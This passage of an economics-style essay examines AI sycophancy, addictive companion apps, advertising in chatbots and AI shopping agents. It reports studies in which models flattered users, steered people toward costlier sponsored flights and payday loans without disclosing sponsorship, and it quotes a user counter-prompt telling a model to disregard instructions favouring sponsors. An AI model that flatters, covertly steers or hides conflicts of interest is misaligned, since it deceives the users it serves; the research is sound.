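Customers pushed in the other direction in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Many users asked for the old model back, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. This shows that a company can lose goodwill by taking away a model that users have grown attached to, even if it thinks the new one is better. It isn't clear evidence that people will pay for flattery, because users may have missed the old model's warmth, its familiarity or some particular ability.

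*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines how people talked about sycophancy on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, using 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from July to December 2025. Many users found the praise irritating or said it made them trust the answers less. One tested ChatGPT with deliberately bad business ideas, and it approved of them all. Others, including people dealing with trauma or isolation, valued the affirmation and sought it out.

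Some users detected the flattery by asking a competing chatbot, such as Claude or Gemini, the same question and getting a more critical answer. Rival companies can thus help consumers even if they say nothing about each other's products, because users can compare the chatbots' answers. Comparing answers protects users less if every company's model flatters to a similar degree. It also depends on users making the effort to compare, and those who post about sycophancy on Reddit are probably more alert to it than most.

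### Competing for the same evening

Some AI services compete mainly for users' time, which companies can turn into subscriptions, purchases or advertising revenue. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models this kind of competition. In the model, each platform chooses how addictive to make its service, and a more addictive service is worse for users overall but harder to put down once they have joined. For example, random prizes might make a game more addictive, and constant notifications might do the same for a social network.

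In the version that Ichihashi and Kim use for their graphs, a user who gives a platform an amount of attention *a* gets a benefit of

1 − *e*^−(*a* − *d*),

where *d* is the platform's addictiveness. Raising *d* lowers the benefit from any given amount of attention but increases the benefit of giving a little more. Each unit of attention costs the user 0.5, because they could have spent it on something else. Users know how addictive each platform is before they join, and can join as many as they like. Solving this version for two different limits on the user's attention gives the following results.

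| Attention available | Platforms | Addictiveness | User's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | One | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | Two | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 1 | One | 0.31 | 0 |
| 1 | Two | 0.16 | 0.07 |

When attention is scarce, competition makes the user worse off. A single platform would get all 0.5 units of the user's attention anyway, so it has no reason to make its service addictive. With two platforms, each makes its service more addictive, and so worse, to take attention from the other. They end up sharing the same 0.5 units, so neither gains from the change.

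Competition helps users when they have more attention to give. A single platform can get more of that attention by becoming more addictive, and it does so up to the point where the user is barely willing to join. If there is a second platform, the user can switch, so both have to make themselves less addictive.

Ichihashi and Kim show that, under fairly general conditions, a large enough number of platforms has the same effect as scarce attention. This is probably the more realistic case for companion apps, which compete with games, videos and social networks as well as with each other. Because people's time is limited, a new companion app has to take hours from something else.

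If each person could join only one platform, platforms would have to compete entirely on being worth joining, and addictiveness would fall to zero. AI companions don't meet this condition, even though many people want only one. A user loyal to one companion can still open a video app instead, so the company gains by making conversations hard to leave.

These results also depend on users knowing what they are joining. Ichihashi and Kim say that their model suits people who recognise addictive features and can stay away from them. Naive users ignore addictiveness when they sign up, just as they ignore the additional price in the earlier models, so a platform can become more addictive without losing them, however many competitors it has. The model may therefore be too optimistic about competition when attention is plentiful.

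The farewell messages that De Freitas and colleagues recorded closely match addictiveness as the model defines it, since they kept people talking for reasons other than enjoyment. One of the six apps didn't use them, so competition hasn't forced every company to adopt the tactic, though the study can't show whether that app earned less as a result.

Ichihashi and Kim consider two remedies. One is to limit how long people can use a platform. In the example, cutting the available attention from 1 to 0.5 raises the user's net benefit from 0 to 0.14 with one platform and from 0.07 to 0.11 with two, because platforms that can't gain extra time have less reason to be addictive. The other is to charge a fixed price. A company that earns the same however long its customers stay would not make its platform addictive, although the price might leave some users worse off than a free service would. Companion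 apps that sell subscriptions only partly fit this description, because many also earn money from advertising or in-app purchases, and users who spend more time in them may be more likely to renew.

If addictive features are expensive enough to develop, platforms would earn more by agreeing to limit them. Each would save the cost of competing over features that mostly shift the same attention between platforms. But no company would want to stop alone, because it would lose users' time to the others.

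### The failure of Character.AI

Character.AI let people talk to invented characters and was once worth more than $1 billion. In October 2026 it announced its bankruptcy, Futurism reported. The company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used it. In early December, Character.AI said that a buyer had bid just over $32 million to win its platform at auction, subject to court approval.

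The bankruptcy doesn't clearly show the market punishing a harmful product, because the lawsuits are a more visible cause than any customer revolt or safer rival. High costs or free competitors with similar products may also have contributed. Character.AI says the service will keep running under its new owner, without the accounts and data of users under 18.

Adult users' data will move with the platform. TechSpot reported that 42 attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. When Caesars went bankrupt, its records of how customers gambled were among its most valuable assets. A companion app's records contain what users confided to a chatbot they may have thought of as a friend, and when they signed up, few can have considered who might later buy those records.

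## Free assistants, advertising and hidden steering

Users of a free assistant still give it their attention when they look at ads, and their data when they describe what they want to buy. They may also get worse advice if the answers favour a company that pays. The Information reports that the vast majority of ChatGPT's users don't subscribe. OpenAI therefore has to earn money from them another way or cover the cost of serving them with money from elsewhere.

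Because the headline price is already zero, companies can pass advertising revenue on to users mainly by improving the free service, for instance with higher message limits or a stronger model. Paying people to use an assistant would attract many who wanted only the money.

### How assistants carry ads

In 2024 OpenAI said it had no current interest in putting ads in ChatGPT, according to Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* (2024). In January 2026 it announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that it planned to place a labelled ad below an answer when a sponsored product was relevant to the conversation. It promised that ads would not influence answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that it would not try to maximise the time people spend in ChatGPT.

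The US test began on 9 February for adults on the free tier and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription. More expensive subscriptions had no ads. OpenAI kept ads away from topics such as health and politics. According to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), free users could also turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day. The difference in messages is an unusually open indication of how much the company values users' attention.

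OpenAI chooses ChatGPT's ads in a separate system from the one that writes the answers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The ad system searches for ads that match the conversation, and a language model also interprets the chat and suggests candidates. The system then runs an auction, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026). By August, advertisers in most campaigns either paid per click or used bidding aimed at outcomes such as sales.

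Keeping the two systems apart makes it less likely that an advertiser's bid will influence an answer. But users have to take OpenAI's word for this. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* points out that they can't audit whether the company has subtly tilted its answers, because they have no access to its training data or methods. It also doubts that advertisers will stay content with ads in a labelled box. OpenAI plans "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users, though it hasn't said that these will include paid answers.

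Other companies carry ads too. Google announced ads in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, in October 2024. It had extended them to eleven more countries by December 2025 (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, *Just Ask for a Table*, 2026). Microsoft has long shown search ads in its Copilot chatbot. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram, so users supply data for advertising even when the chat contains no ads. Perplexity, an AI search company, sold sponsored follow-up questions but has reportedly phased them out (*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, 2026).

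### Whether rivals return the money

ChatGPT's ads were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August 2026, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By autumn they had expanded to 83 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. In early December, OpenAI's finance chief put the annual rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $3 billion figure is extrapolated from a few unusually busy shopping days, so the rate may not last.

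OpenAI told investors to expect $2.5 billion from ads in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Ad revenue for 2026 will almost certainly fall well short of that target, since its annual rate was below $2.5 billion until late November. The 2030 target also looks ambitious, because WPP Media expects generative AI ads from all companies together to reach $100 billion that year (cited in Axios, 2026).

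Advertising revenue of $3 billion, spread across more than a billion weekly users, is less than $3 per user a year. OpenAI's projection for 2030, which assumes 2.75 billion weekly users, works out at about $36 each. Whether the zero price stops competition from returning this revenue to users depends on what a free user costs to serve. Suppose, for illustration, that the cost is $10 a year and the normal markup is $2. The headline price would then settle at $12 minus the advertising revenue per user, if prices could fall below zero.

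| Ad revenue per user | Price without a floor | Company's profit per user at a price of zero |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | $9 | −$7 |
| $12 | $0 | $2 |
| $36 | −$24 | $26 |

In the first row, the floor doesn't matter because users receive more than their ads bring in, and investors or paying customers cover the difference. This is probably closer to the present situation, because the models are expensive to run. The floor matters once ads bring in more than $12 per user. At $36, the company has $24 per user that it can't hand back as a lower price.

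Rivals might still spend that $24 on improving the free service to compete for users, but some of it would be wasted. The first $12 of extra computing might be worth $15 to a user, and the next $12 only $5. A company that can't attract users with cash may spend the full $24 on each user to provide $20 of benefit. If users can't tell which free assistant is better, companies have less reason to spend the money.

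OpenAI says that ads support higher usage limits, but its announcements don't include figures for the increase. Because ads began in the US months before they reached India or most of Europe, researchers could estimate the increase by comparing how free limits changed in each place. This would work only if OpenAI sets its limits country by country. If the limits are the same everywhere, the comparison would not show any increase that ads had paid for.

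### How readily models favour a sponsor

A company could make its assistant favour sponsors with a few sentences of private instructions. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models, each acting as a flight-booking assistant for a company that earned extra commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the models to favour those airlines but did not require it. Each model chose between a sponsored flight and a much cheaper unsponsored one.

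Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. The models didn't lie about the flights, but when a user had already chosen another airline, many brought up the sponsored one. On average, they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of those cases.

Maier and colleagues repeated the tests with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time, but the share was 65% or 71% when a different AI model judged the same replies. The exact rates are therefore less certain than the general finding that a mild instruction is often enough to make a model recommend the sponsored option.

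Both studies found that models were more likely to recommend the expensive flight to richer users. In Maier and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended it 10–15% of the time to a user with $500 and around 90% of the time to one with $200,000. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% made almost no difference. The recommendations seem to have depended on whether the customer could afford the flight, and very little on how much the website would gain. This differs from targeting naive customers, since a rich traveller may be able to spot a bad deal.

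The flight test also shows why better free service may not make up for bad advice. The sponsored flights cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the others $500 to $700. At the midpoints, a traveller who follows the advice pays $750 too much. A 20% commission on the ticket is $270, so even if a booking site returned the whole commission to its users, they would still be $480 worse off. The airline keeps the rest, unless airlines bid against each other until their extra profit all goes to commissions.

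Poor users got no such protection when the sponsor was a payday lender. Maier and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mentioned payday loans in all 200 conversations with users in financial distress, and the open-weight models did so in 96%. They counted mentions by searching for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", and estimate that fewer than 2% were warnings. In Wu and colleagues' trials, the newer GPT-5.1 recommended the loans 71% of the time.

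These results show what models do when a business asks them to favour sponsors. They aren't evidence that ChatGPT favours its advertisers in its answers, and OpenAI says it doesn't. The results apply more directly to the chatbots that shops and travel sites run on their own pages, where the business writes the instructions and earns the commission.

### Whether people notice, and whether labels help

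In the shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, regular e-book readers each picked a book to keep from a large catalogue, using either a search page or one of five leading AI models. The researchers had randomly selected a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had promoted. The last column below shows how accurate they were, counting those who noticed no bias as zero.

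| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Higher in search results | 22% | 3% |
| First in the chatbot's list, described neutrally | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot persuades | 61% | 18% |
| Chatbot persuades, with labels and a warning | 56% | 35% |
| Chatbot persuades and hides its intent | 41% | 10% |

Labels and a warning did not significantly reduce the chatbot's persuasive effect. More than half of the people who knew that it would promote some books still chose a promoted one. Hiding the intent made people less likely to notice the promotion but also made the chatbot less persuasive. A company that wanted to avoid detection would therefore lose some sales, although 41% of people still chose a promoted book when the intent was hidden, about twice the rate expected by chance.

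OpenAI's labelled boxes are closer to the second row than the third, because the assistant doesn't argue for the product. If the comparison holds, the current format probably changes what people choose much less than the headline result suggests. But the comparison is loose, because the books in the second row had no label and appeared among the chatbot's own recommendations.

The readers did not lose much. They could swap their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded were about as likely to keep it as anyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, about 5 percentage points fewer of them wanted to keep their choice. Since the sponsored books were chosen at random, they were presumably as good as the others on average. The harm would be larger if sponsors paid to promote their worst or most expensive products, as they did in the flight tests.

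### Whether users can stay and avoid the steering

Under the curse of debiasing, a firm that exposes a rival's charge wins no customers if they can avoid the charge and stay with the rival. Labelled ads fit this closely. A ChatGPT user who distrusts ads can ignore them, or turn them off and accept fewer messages. A competitor that taught users to do this would reduce OpenAI's revenue, but those users would get a better free service without switching.

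Advice that favours a sponsor should be harder to avoid, because it is part of the answer. Maier and colleagues tested whether a short addition to the user's question could counteract it. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the user added | Open-weight models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 53% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20% | 17% |
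| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 4% | 2% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 2% | 7% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1% | 0% |

The last request, for a table, worked better than anything the researchers tried from the company's side. Telling GPT-4o to consider only the customer's interests cut its rate from 45% to 26%, while asking for the table cut it to zero. So an informed user can apparently keep using the assistant and avoid the steering by adding one sentence, which is what the curse of debiasing requires.

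But flights are an easy case because the assistant already had both options and their prices, and the user told it to choose the cheaper one. Someone who asks which therapist, mattress or investment to choose can't reduce the answer to a single number. The businesses' instructions were also mild. A company that wanted to defeat the request could tell its assistant to leave cheaper options out of the table, which neither study tried. Users who don't suspect anything also won't think to make the request.

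Maier and colleagues expect price comparison services to limit the damage, as they did for airfares, because checking an answer elsewhere takes little effort. They make an exception for the payday loans, since a person in financial distress may take the first offer. Sellers could also move their charges to parts of the price that the comparison doesn't cover, as they did on Pricewatch.

### Anthropic's campaign

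In early February 2026, days before OpenAI's test began, Anthropic promised to keep its assistant, Claude, free of ads. It advertised the promise during the Super Bowl with commercials in which people asked for advice and an actor playing the chatbot drifted into a sales pitch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the commercials were funny but "clearly dishonest", because OpenAI would never run ads like the ones they showed. He also said Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people, while OpenAI wanted to reach billions of people who couldn't pay.

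The disagreement matches the distinction between charges that users can avoid and charges they can't. Anthropic's commercials showed advertising that users could escape only by leaving the assistant, whereas OpenAI was selling ads that users could ignore while they kept using it. A commercial about a labelled box below the answer would have been fairer, but in theory it would have given viewers less reason to switch.

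Anthropic was also well placed to run such a campaign because it earned its money from businesses and subscribers. Like Vanguard with its index funds, it had little to lose by exposing how its rivals made money.

The campaign seems to have brought in some users. The bank BNP Paribas estimated that Claude's daily users rose 11% after the game, compared with 2.7% for ChatGPT and 1.4% for Google's Gemini, CNBC reported. ChatGPT had far more users to begin with, so it may still have gained more people. A Super Bowl commercial also makes a product better known whatever its message. The effect is hard to trace further because Claude's much larger surge at the end of February followed a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

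In March, OpenAI reported that the ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few users were dismissing them, but it published no figures for either claim. By the end of August, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, up from nearly 900 million before the ads. As with StubHub's hidden fees, this growth doesn't prove that users were content, but there is no sign that many left. OpenAI also expanded its ads to dozens of countries despite the campaign.

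It is hard for users to check any company's promise not to advertise. Anthropic left room to change its policy, saying it would explain its reasons if it did, and OpenAI changed its position in little more than a year. Anthropic's promise also covers only its own assistant, and a travel site that builds a chatbot on Claude may decide to sell paid advice. When Wu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a sponsor to favour, the model did not disclose the sponsorship in 98% of the cases where it mentioned the sponsor's flight. Anthropic's decision not to sell paid advice is therefore the main protection Claude's users have against it.

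### Advertising as a way to widen access

Altman's other argument, about people who can't pay, is harder to answer. A Go subscription costs $96 a year, while ads currently bring in less than $3 per user. Someone who values ChatGPT at $50 a year won't subscribe, but would accept some ads to keep using it. If ads cover the cost of serving that person, then the user, OpenAI and a small business that finds a customer can all gain. OpenAI makes this case when it describes ads as a way to give more people access with fewer limits.

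ChatGPT was free for more than three years before it carried ads, so ads were not necessary to launch a free service. They may still be necessary to sustain one, since investors won't cover the losses forever. A company without advertising would have to pay for its free users out of subscriptions and business sales, and would probably set tighter limits on their use.

Most advertisers pay for clicks or sales, so the users who respond to ads fund the free service. If one user in ten responds, that user brings in about $30 a year at the current rate and subsidizes the other nine. This is harmless if people are glad they bought what the ads led them to. But if the ads work mainly on people who misjudge what they are buying, the free assistant depends on the same cross-subsidy as the hotel room and the free bank account. OpenAI could help settle the question by publishing how often people return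 or cancel purchases made through its ads, compared with purchases made after an ordinary search.

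## AI agents that shop for the consumer

A hotel gains nothing by teaching a rival's guests to avoid add-ons, because those guests stay with the rival. The maker of a shopping agent has no rooms to sell, so it can earn a subscription or a commission by helping people get the best deal from whichever hotel they choose. Agents might therefore expose charges that competing sellers leave hidden. But sellers can respond, and agents make mistakes.

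### Finding a cheaper seller

In a 2025 experiment that Huang and Xiao cite, 1,608 people received $15 each and bought real gift cards in an online marketplace. The researchers varied the prices shown at the start and end of the purchase, across 33 levels. Drip pricing raised the average price people paid for the same card compared with transparent pricing, and the increase levelled off at about 10%.

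Some participants, chosen at random, had an automated assistant that pointed out a cheaper offer for the same card and linked to it. The assistant made overpayment 63% less common. It also reduced the amount overpaid so much that a seller in this market would have earned more from transparent pricing than from drip pricing.

The conditions were favourable. The fees were mandatory, so a buyer who learned about them couldn't avoid them and pay only the low headline price. The cards were identical, so buyers had no reason to stay with the more expensive seller.

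Participants who encountered drip pricing trusted the marketplace less, even though an independent seller had set the fees. The assistant reduced their trust somewhat further. A marketplace that cares about its reputation therefore has a reason to ban drip pricing, but also a reason to keep out tools that draw attention to the practice.

### Fees that an agent can avoid

Agents may be less effective against charges that an informed customer can avoid. In Gabaix and Laibson's hotel example, a room costs $100 to supply, and guests spend $20 on add-ons unless they make an effort equivalent to $10 to avoid them. Suppose an agent can avoid the add-ons effortlessly, and all guests without agents are naive.

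| Guests with agents | Room rate | Guest with an agent pays | Guest without an agent pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $80 | – | $100 |
| 40% | $88 | $88 | $108 |
| 80% | $96 | $96 | $116 |
| 95% | $99 | $99 | $119 |

An honest hotel that charges $100 with free add-ons attracts nobody in any of these rows. Guests with agents get a better deal from the hotel that hides its charges, and the other guests see only that hotel's lower room rate. Without agents, hotels in this example disclose their charges once fewer than half of guests are naive, because guests find it a nuisance to avoid the add-ons and an honest hotel saves them the trouble. Agents remove that nuisance, so hiding the charges stays profitable until almost everyone has an agent. As more guests get agents, the cross-subsidy makes those without one pay more and more.

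Huang and Xiao cite a simulation by Khaled and Ahmed Abdelghany with a similar result. As booking bots spread, the simulated airlines earned money from drip pricing only on customers who still booked for themselves.

### A simulated car rental market

Huang and Xiao tested the warning in a simulation where language models played 200 renters, their assistants and six car rental companies. The companies charged about $70 a day for a car that cost them $80 to supply, and made up the difference with two fees. One was a refuelling charge of up to $15, which renters could avoid only by filling the tank themselves. The other was a preselected add-on of up to $12, which either the renter or an assistant could cancel online before a deadline given deep in the contract.

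The simulated renters read the terms on about 83% of days, yet without an assistant they cancelled the add-on in time on only 36% of rentals. An assistant with permission to cancel raised that share to 97%. One that could only give advice and reminders raised it to 93%, so most of the benefit came from having a definite plan to follow.

Assistants also helped renters avoid ending up without a car. Unassisted renters failed to book one on about one day in six and paid $120 for taxis instead. This almost never happened to renters with an assistant.

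Half of the renters then received assistants. While the companies couldn't change their prices or fees, those renters saved $13.70 a day. The companies then adapted, raising their daily rates by $4.40 and recovering a little over half of the lost fee revenue, and the saving fell to $8.70. About $5.00 of that came from lower bills and $3.70 from no longer missing out on a car.

The companies also cut the fees, and about a fifth of the time a company charged neither fee. This helped people without assistants, who paid the add-on less often. Huang and Xiao had kept a tenth of the renters permanently without assistants to see whether they would bear the cost. Their daily spending rose by an average of $0.40, with a plausible range from a fall of $0.60 to a rise of $1.30. A version of the market that used simple rules instead of language models had predicted a rise of $3.60.

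This is encouraging, but it may depend on how much the simulated renters read. They read their contracts on most days, while Huang and Xiao cite field research in which between 0.1% and 1% of shoppers opened a software licence. The model failed a test that Huang and Xiao had set in advance to screen out models that read this much, and they went ahead under a fallback plan. When they replaced the renters with simple programs that didn't read, the companies defended their fees, and people without assistants paid about $5.60 a day more. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect, but the programs' reading habits were closer to those of real shoppers.

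The outcome also depended on which AI the companies used. With the same renters and assistants but a different language model setting the prices, companies charged no fees 87% of the time. In another variation, the researchers told the companies that a pricing tool would set their fees, and the companies charged no fees 89% of the time, up from 19%. The saving from having an assistant fell from $10.40 to $5.10 a day because there were fewer fees to avoid. Sellers who market an agent for the fees it avoids may therefore lose some of their market if the agent leads companies to drop those fees.

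### Making it hard to cancel

The simulated companies could also obstruct cancellation. Requiring a phone call was by far the most effective obstacle, cutting the share of assisted renters who cancelled in time from 97% to 13%. The assistants couldn't make calls. An assistant that could might get round the requirement, though a company could respond with long queues or identity checks.

Few companies used obstruction as a defence in the main simulations. On average, about 0.3 of the six companies were using it at any time. Most chose to qualify for a verified transparency badge, which required them to list both fees and leave the cancellation page unchanged. The badge was worth about $6.50 to a renter and $2 to an assistant, so companies earned more by qualifying for it than by obstructing.

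Such a badge lets buyers recognise honest companies without studying the contract, which advertising often can't do. But it works only if buyers look for it and trust whoever verifies it. In the runs where renters didn't read, about half of the companies obstructed cancellation. Huang and Xiao conclude that regulators should watch cancellation especially closely, because that is where a seller can most easily disable an agent.

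### When a more accurate buyer does worse

Agents also have to understand the offers they compare, and sellers can make those offers harder to understand. Ning (2026) examined this in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, using a simulated subscription market with two sellers. Each seller picked a monthly markup of 0, 4 or 8 and one of three descriptions of the same fees: a plain one, one with the clauses rearranged, or one with quantities that the buyer had to convert. The buyer was a small language model, Qwen3-8B, which was given the value of each service to the customer and could decline both.

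Ning compared two ways of helping the model. In one, the model wrote a formula for each contract's total cost, and ordinary software did the arithmetic and picked the better offer. In the other, the model received the correct totals and made the choice itself.

Ning measured the model's choices for every combination of offers and calculated which combinations the sellers would stick to, given how much each would earn, rather than having the sellers learn or adapt during the simulation. The last column below gives the consumer's result under the worst of these combinations, minus a small charge for computing. The gains are in the simulation's own money units.

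| Help for the AI buyer | Chose the best option | Average gain if all offers are equally common | Worst-case gain once sellers respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 15.3 | −1.1 |
| Calculator | 84% | 31.9 | 32.9 |
| Correct totals | 69% | 26.9 | 53.1 |

The calculator made fewer mistakes, and its mistakes cost less on average, but they happened where sellers could profit from them. In one case, the model's formulas left out some charges, giving 162 for a contract that cost 166.8 and 129 for one that cost 288. The software compared these totals correctly and so picked the more expensive contract.

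Such errors made complicated descriptions more profitable. If its rival's offer stayed the same, a seller facing the calculator earned 28.2 with rearranged clauses and 17.7 with plain ones. Cutting its markup from 4 to 0 lowered its profit from 28.2 to 20.4. When the buyer had the correct totals, the same cut raised the profit of a seller with a plain description from 31.9 to 34.2. In the calculated outcomes, sellers therefore charged a markup of 4 when facing the calculator and no markup when the buyer had the correct totals.

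More reasoning did not solve the problem. In a subset of 12 scenarios, letting the unaided model think for much longer raised its share of best choices to 87%, but the worst-case gain was still −4.3. The calculator's figures in the same scenarios were 82% and 18.1. Ning proves that sellers would have no reason to complicate their prices if a buyer compared every offer perfectly, but an agent can apparently come fairly close to perfect comparison and still reward confusing offers.

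The ranking of the two kinds of help is uncertain. When Ning repeatedly drew new samples from the 48 scenarios and recalculated the outcomes, the advantage of correct totals ranged from −13 to 34. The study used one small model, and each seller had only nine possible offers, none with a markup below zero. The study also supplied the correct totals, whereas in a real market someone has to work them out and keep them up to date. A law requiring sellers to show full prices would provide some of these totals, which could help agents as well as people, even agents that are already good at arithmetic.

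### When agents soften price competition

Agents can weaken price competition even if they understand every offer. In a 2026 theory paper cited by Huang and Xiao, Brendan Lucier and colleagues find that easier search can help buyers even after sellers respond, but that better-informed search can weaken competition. This could happen, for example, if an agent learns exactly which product suits its user, because a rival then has to offer a much larger discount to win that user over. In the additional-price model, this would raise the normal markup *t* and therefore the total that buyers pay.

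People who don't use agents can also gain or lose. In a 2026 model by Yann Delaprez and Ali Hortaçsu, cited by Huang and Xiao, two firms each charge all consumers the same price. When some consumers let a language model choose for them, this uniform pricing transfers money between those consumers and the ones who choose for themselves.

The way an assistant presents its advice also matters. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, model a shop that offers two products and an AI that can also find a third elsewhere. The AI is either an assistant, which recommends the best two of the three and lets the shopper choose, or an agent, which chooses the best one itself. Shoppers who compare products themselves give too much weight to whichever stands out, price or quality.

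Suppose, with invented numbers, that a premium coffee machine is worth $100 to a shopper, a mid-range one $80 and a basic one $40. Without AI, the shopper sees the premium machine at $50 and the basic one at $25. The premium machine costs twice as much but is worth two and a half times as much, so its quality stands out. The shopper buys it and gains $50.

An assistant then brings the mid-range machine into the market at $32, and the premium machine falls to $45. The assistant correctly recommends these two. The premium machine is still the better buy, since the shopper would gain $55 from it and $48 from the mid-range machine. But it now costs about 40% more for only 25% more value, so its price stands out. If the shopper buys the mid-range machine for this reason, they gain less than they did before the assistant arrived.

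Consumers as a group can still gain from lower prices when shoppers underrate differences in quality, because this limits how much a premium seller can charge. An agent that made the choice itself would avoid this mistake, but it could also lead to higher prices because it would give those differences their full weight. Guo and colleagues show that these effects can occur in a stylised market but do not measure how often they occur.

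### Agents with their own biases

Real agents don't judge products as accurately as those in that model. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product from the top half of the listings 77% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash showed similar patterns. All three models are now several generations old. In another test market, agents favoured the first proposal they received so strongly that replying quickly gave sellers 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering a better product.

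People have such biases too, but those biases vary from person to person. An agent used by millions of people would make the same mistake for all of them, so a seller that found out which listing features influence the agent's choices could use the same tactic wherever the agent shops. The seller wouldn't need to know why the tactic worked, since ordinary testing would show which listings sold best.

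Affonso simulated a marketplace with six sellers and one shopping agent. The marketplace decided whether to rank products by quality or by how much sellers paid, which products to give a badge, and whether to add decoys. Sellers decided how much to pay for a better position and how heavily to tailor their descriptions to the agent. The marketplace and the sellers learned by trial and error over 20,000 rounds. The table shows how much consumers lost, compared with a market that ranked products by quality and had honest descriptions.

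| What could sway the agent | Consumers' loss |
|---|---|
| Position only | 29.4% |
| Badges only | 22.1% |
| Tailored descriptions only | −10.3% (a gain) |
| Decoys only | −0.7% |
| Position and badges | 38.8% |
| All four | 37.1% |

Position bias alone produced about four fifths of the loss in the full model. However, the agent was a formula rather than a language model, and the formula gave position a very large weight. With the paper's quality and price figures, the agent would be only about 6% more likely to choose the best product than the worst if both were in the same position. Moving a product from the middle of the list to the top would make the agent nearly four times as likely to choose it, so whoever ranked the products largely determined the choice. The simulation shows how much harm such an agent could do, but not whether position influences today's agents that strongly.

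Affonso also argues that marketplaces and sellers do more harm together than separately. Consumers gained 9.6% when only the sellers learned, because better sellers earned more per sale and could spend more on tailoring their descriptions. Consumers lost 27.0% when only the marketplace learned, and 37.1% when both did. The two separate effects add up to a loss of 17.4%, less than half the loss when both learned. But the marketplace's only income was from sellers' bids, and sellers who weren't learning never bid. When only the marketplace learned, it would therefore have earned nothing however it ranked the products, so it is unclear what it was learning or how reliable the comparison is.

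When the marketplace gave some weight to quality in its ranking, sellers' efforts to influence the agent helped consumers slightly. They did serious harm only when payment alone determined the ranking. Adding sellers did not reliably reduce consumers' loss, which rose from 17% with four sellers to 37% with six, then fell to 20% with 36.

Other researchers have tested language models directly. Ning cites a 2026 audit by Buecheler and colleagues that studied how cues from sellers influence seven models. The audit used price-equivalent measures, which express a cue's influence as a change in price. If a badge sways an agent as much as a $5 discount would, a seller that gets the badge can charge almost $5 more without losing the sale. Ning also cites Wadi and Ma, who studied how eight models shop when the cost of information and the purchasing instructions change.

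Huang and Xiao cite a 2025 study by Devin Ersoy and colleagues of how dark patterns affect AI agents that use websites. A countdown timer may not hurry an agent, but a preselected box still adds a charge if the agent leaves it checked. In Huang and Xiao's own simulation, assistants with permission to cancel the preselected add-on tried to do so only about two thirds of the time, and 94% of those attempts succeeded. Renters made many of the remaining cancellations themselves by following the assistant's plan.

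Companies that make agents could reduce some of these biases, for instance by having the agent read the same list in several orders. Competition would reward them only if users could tell the difference. Someone whose agent picks a decent toaster doesn't see the better one near the bottom of the page. Independent tests of how much agents overpay would give companies a measure to compete on.

### Agents that belong to the shop

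Many of the agents available today belong to companies that run marketplaces. Amazon says 250 million customers have used its assistant Rufus, according to Affonso. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping can compare products, fill a cart and make routine purchases, as Guo and colleagues describe. Amazon can also show customers more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants, and its *Buy for Me* feature can place orders for tens of millions of those products.

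A marketplace's own agent has the advantage of access to the customer's order history and address, and it can't be locked out of the site. But the marketplace also ranks the products, sells the advertising and collects the commissions. In Guo and colleagues' model, the shop earns nothing when its AI sends a customer to an outside seller, so even the most profitable AI design can earn the shop less than having no AI. The AI in the model still serves the customer as well as it can, but a real shop could protect its income by making its agent a little less helpful.

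Affonso suggests preventing a company from running a marketplace, ranking the products sold there and controlling a shopping agent all at once. This would remove the most direct conflict of interest, but agents independent of the marketplace can have conflicts too. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can research products and buy them with the user's approval. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so its agent isn't necessarily more neutral than a shop's.

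### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

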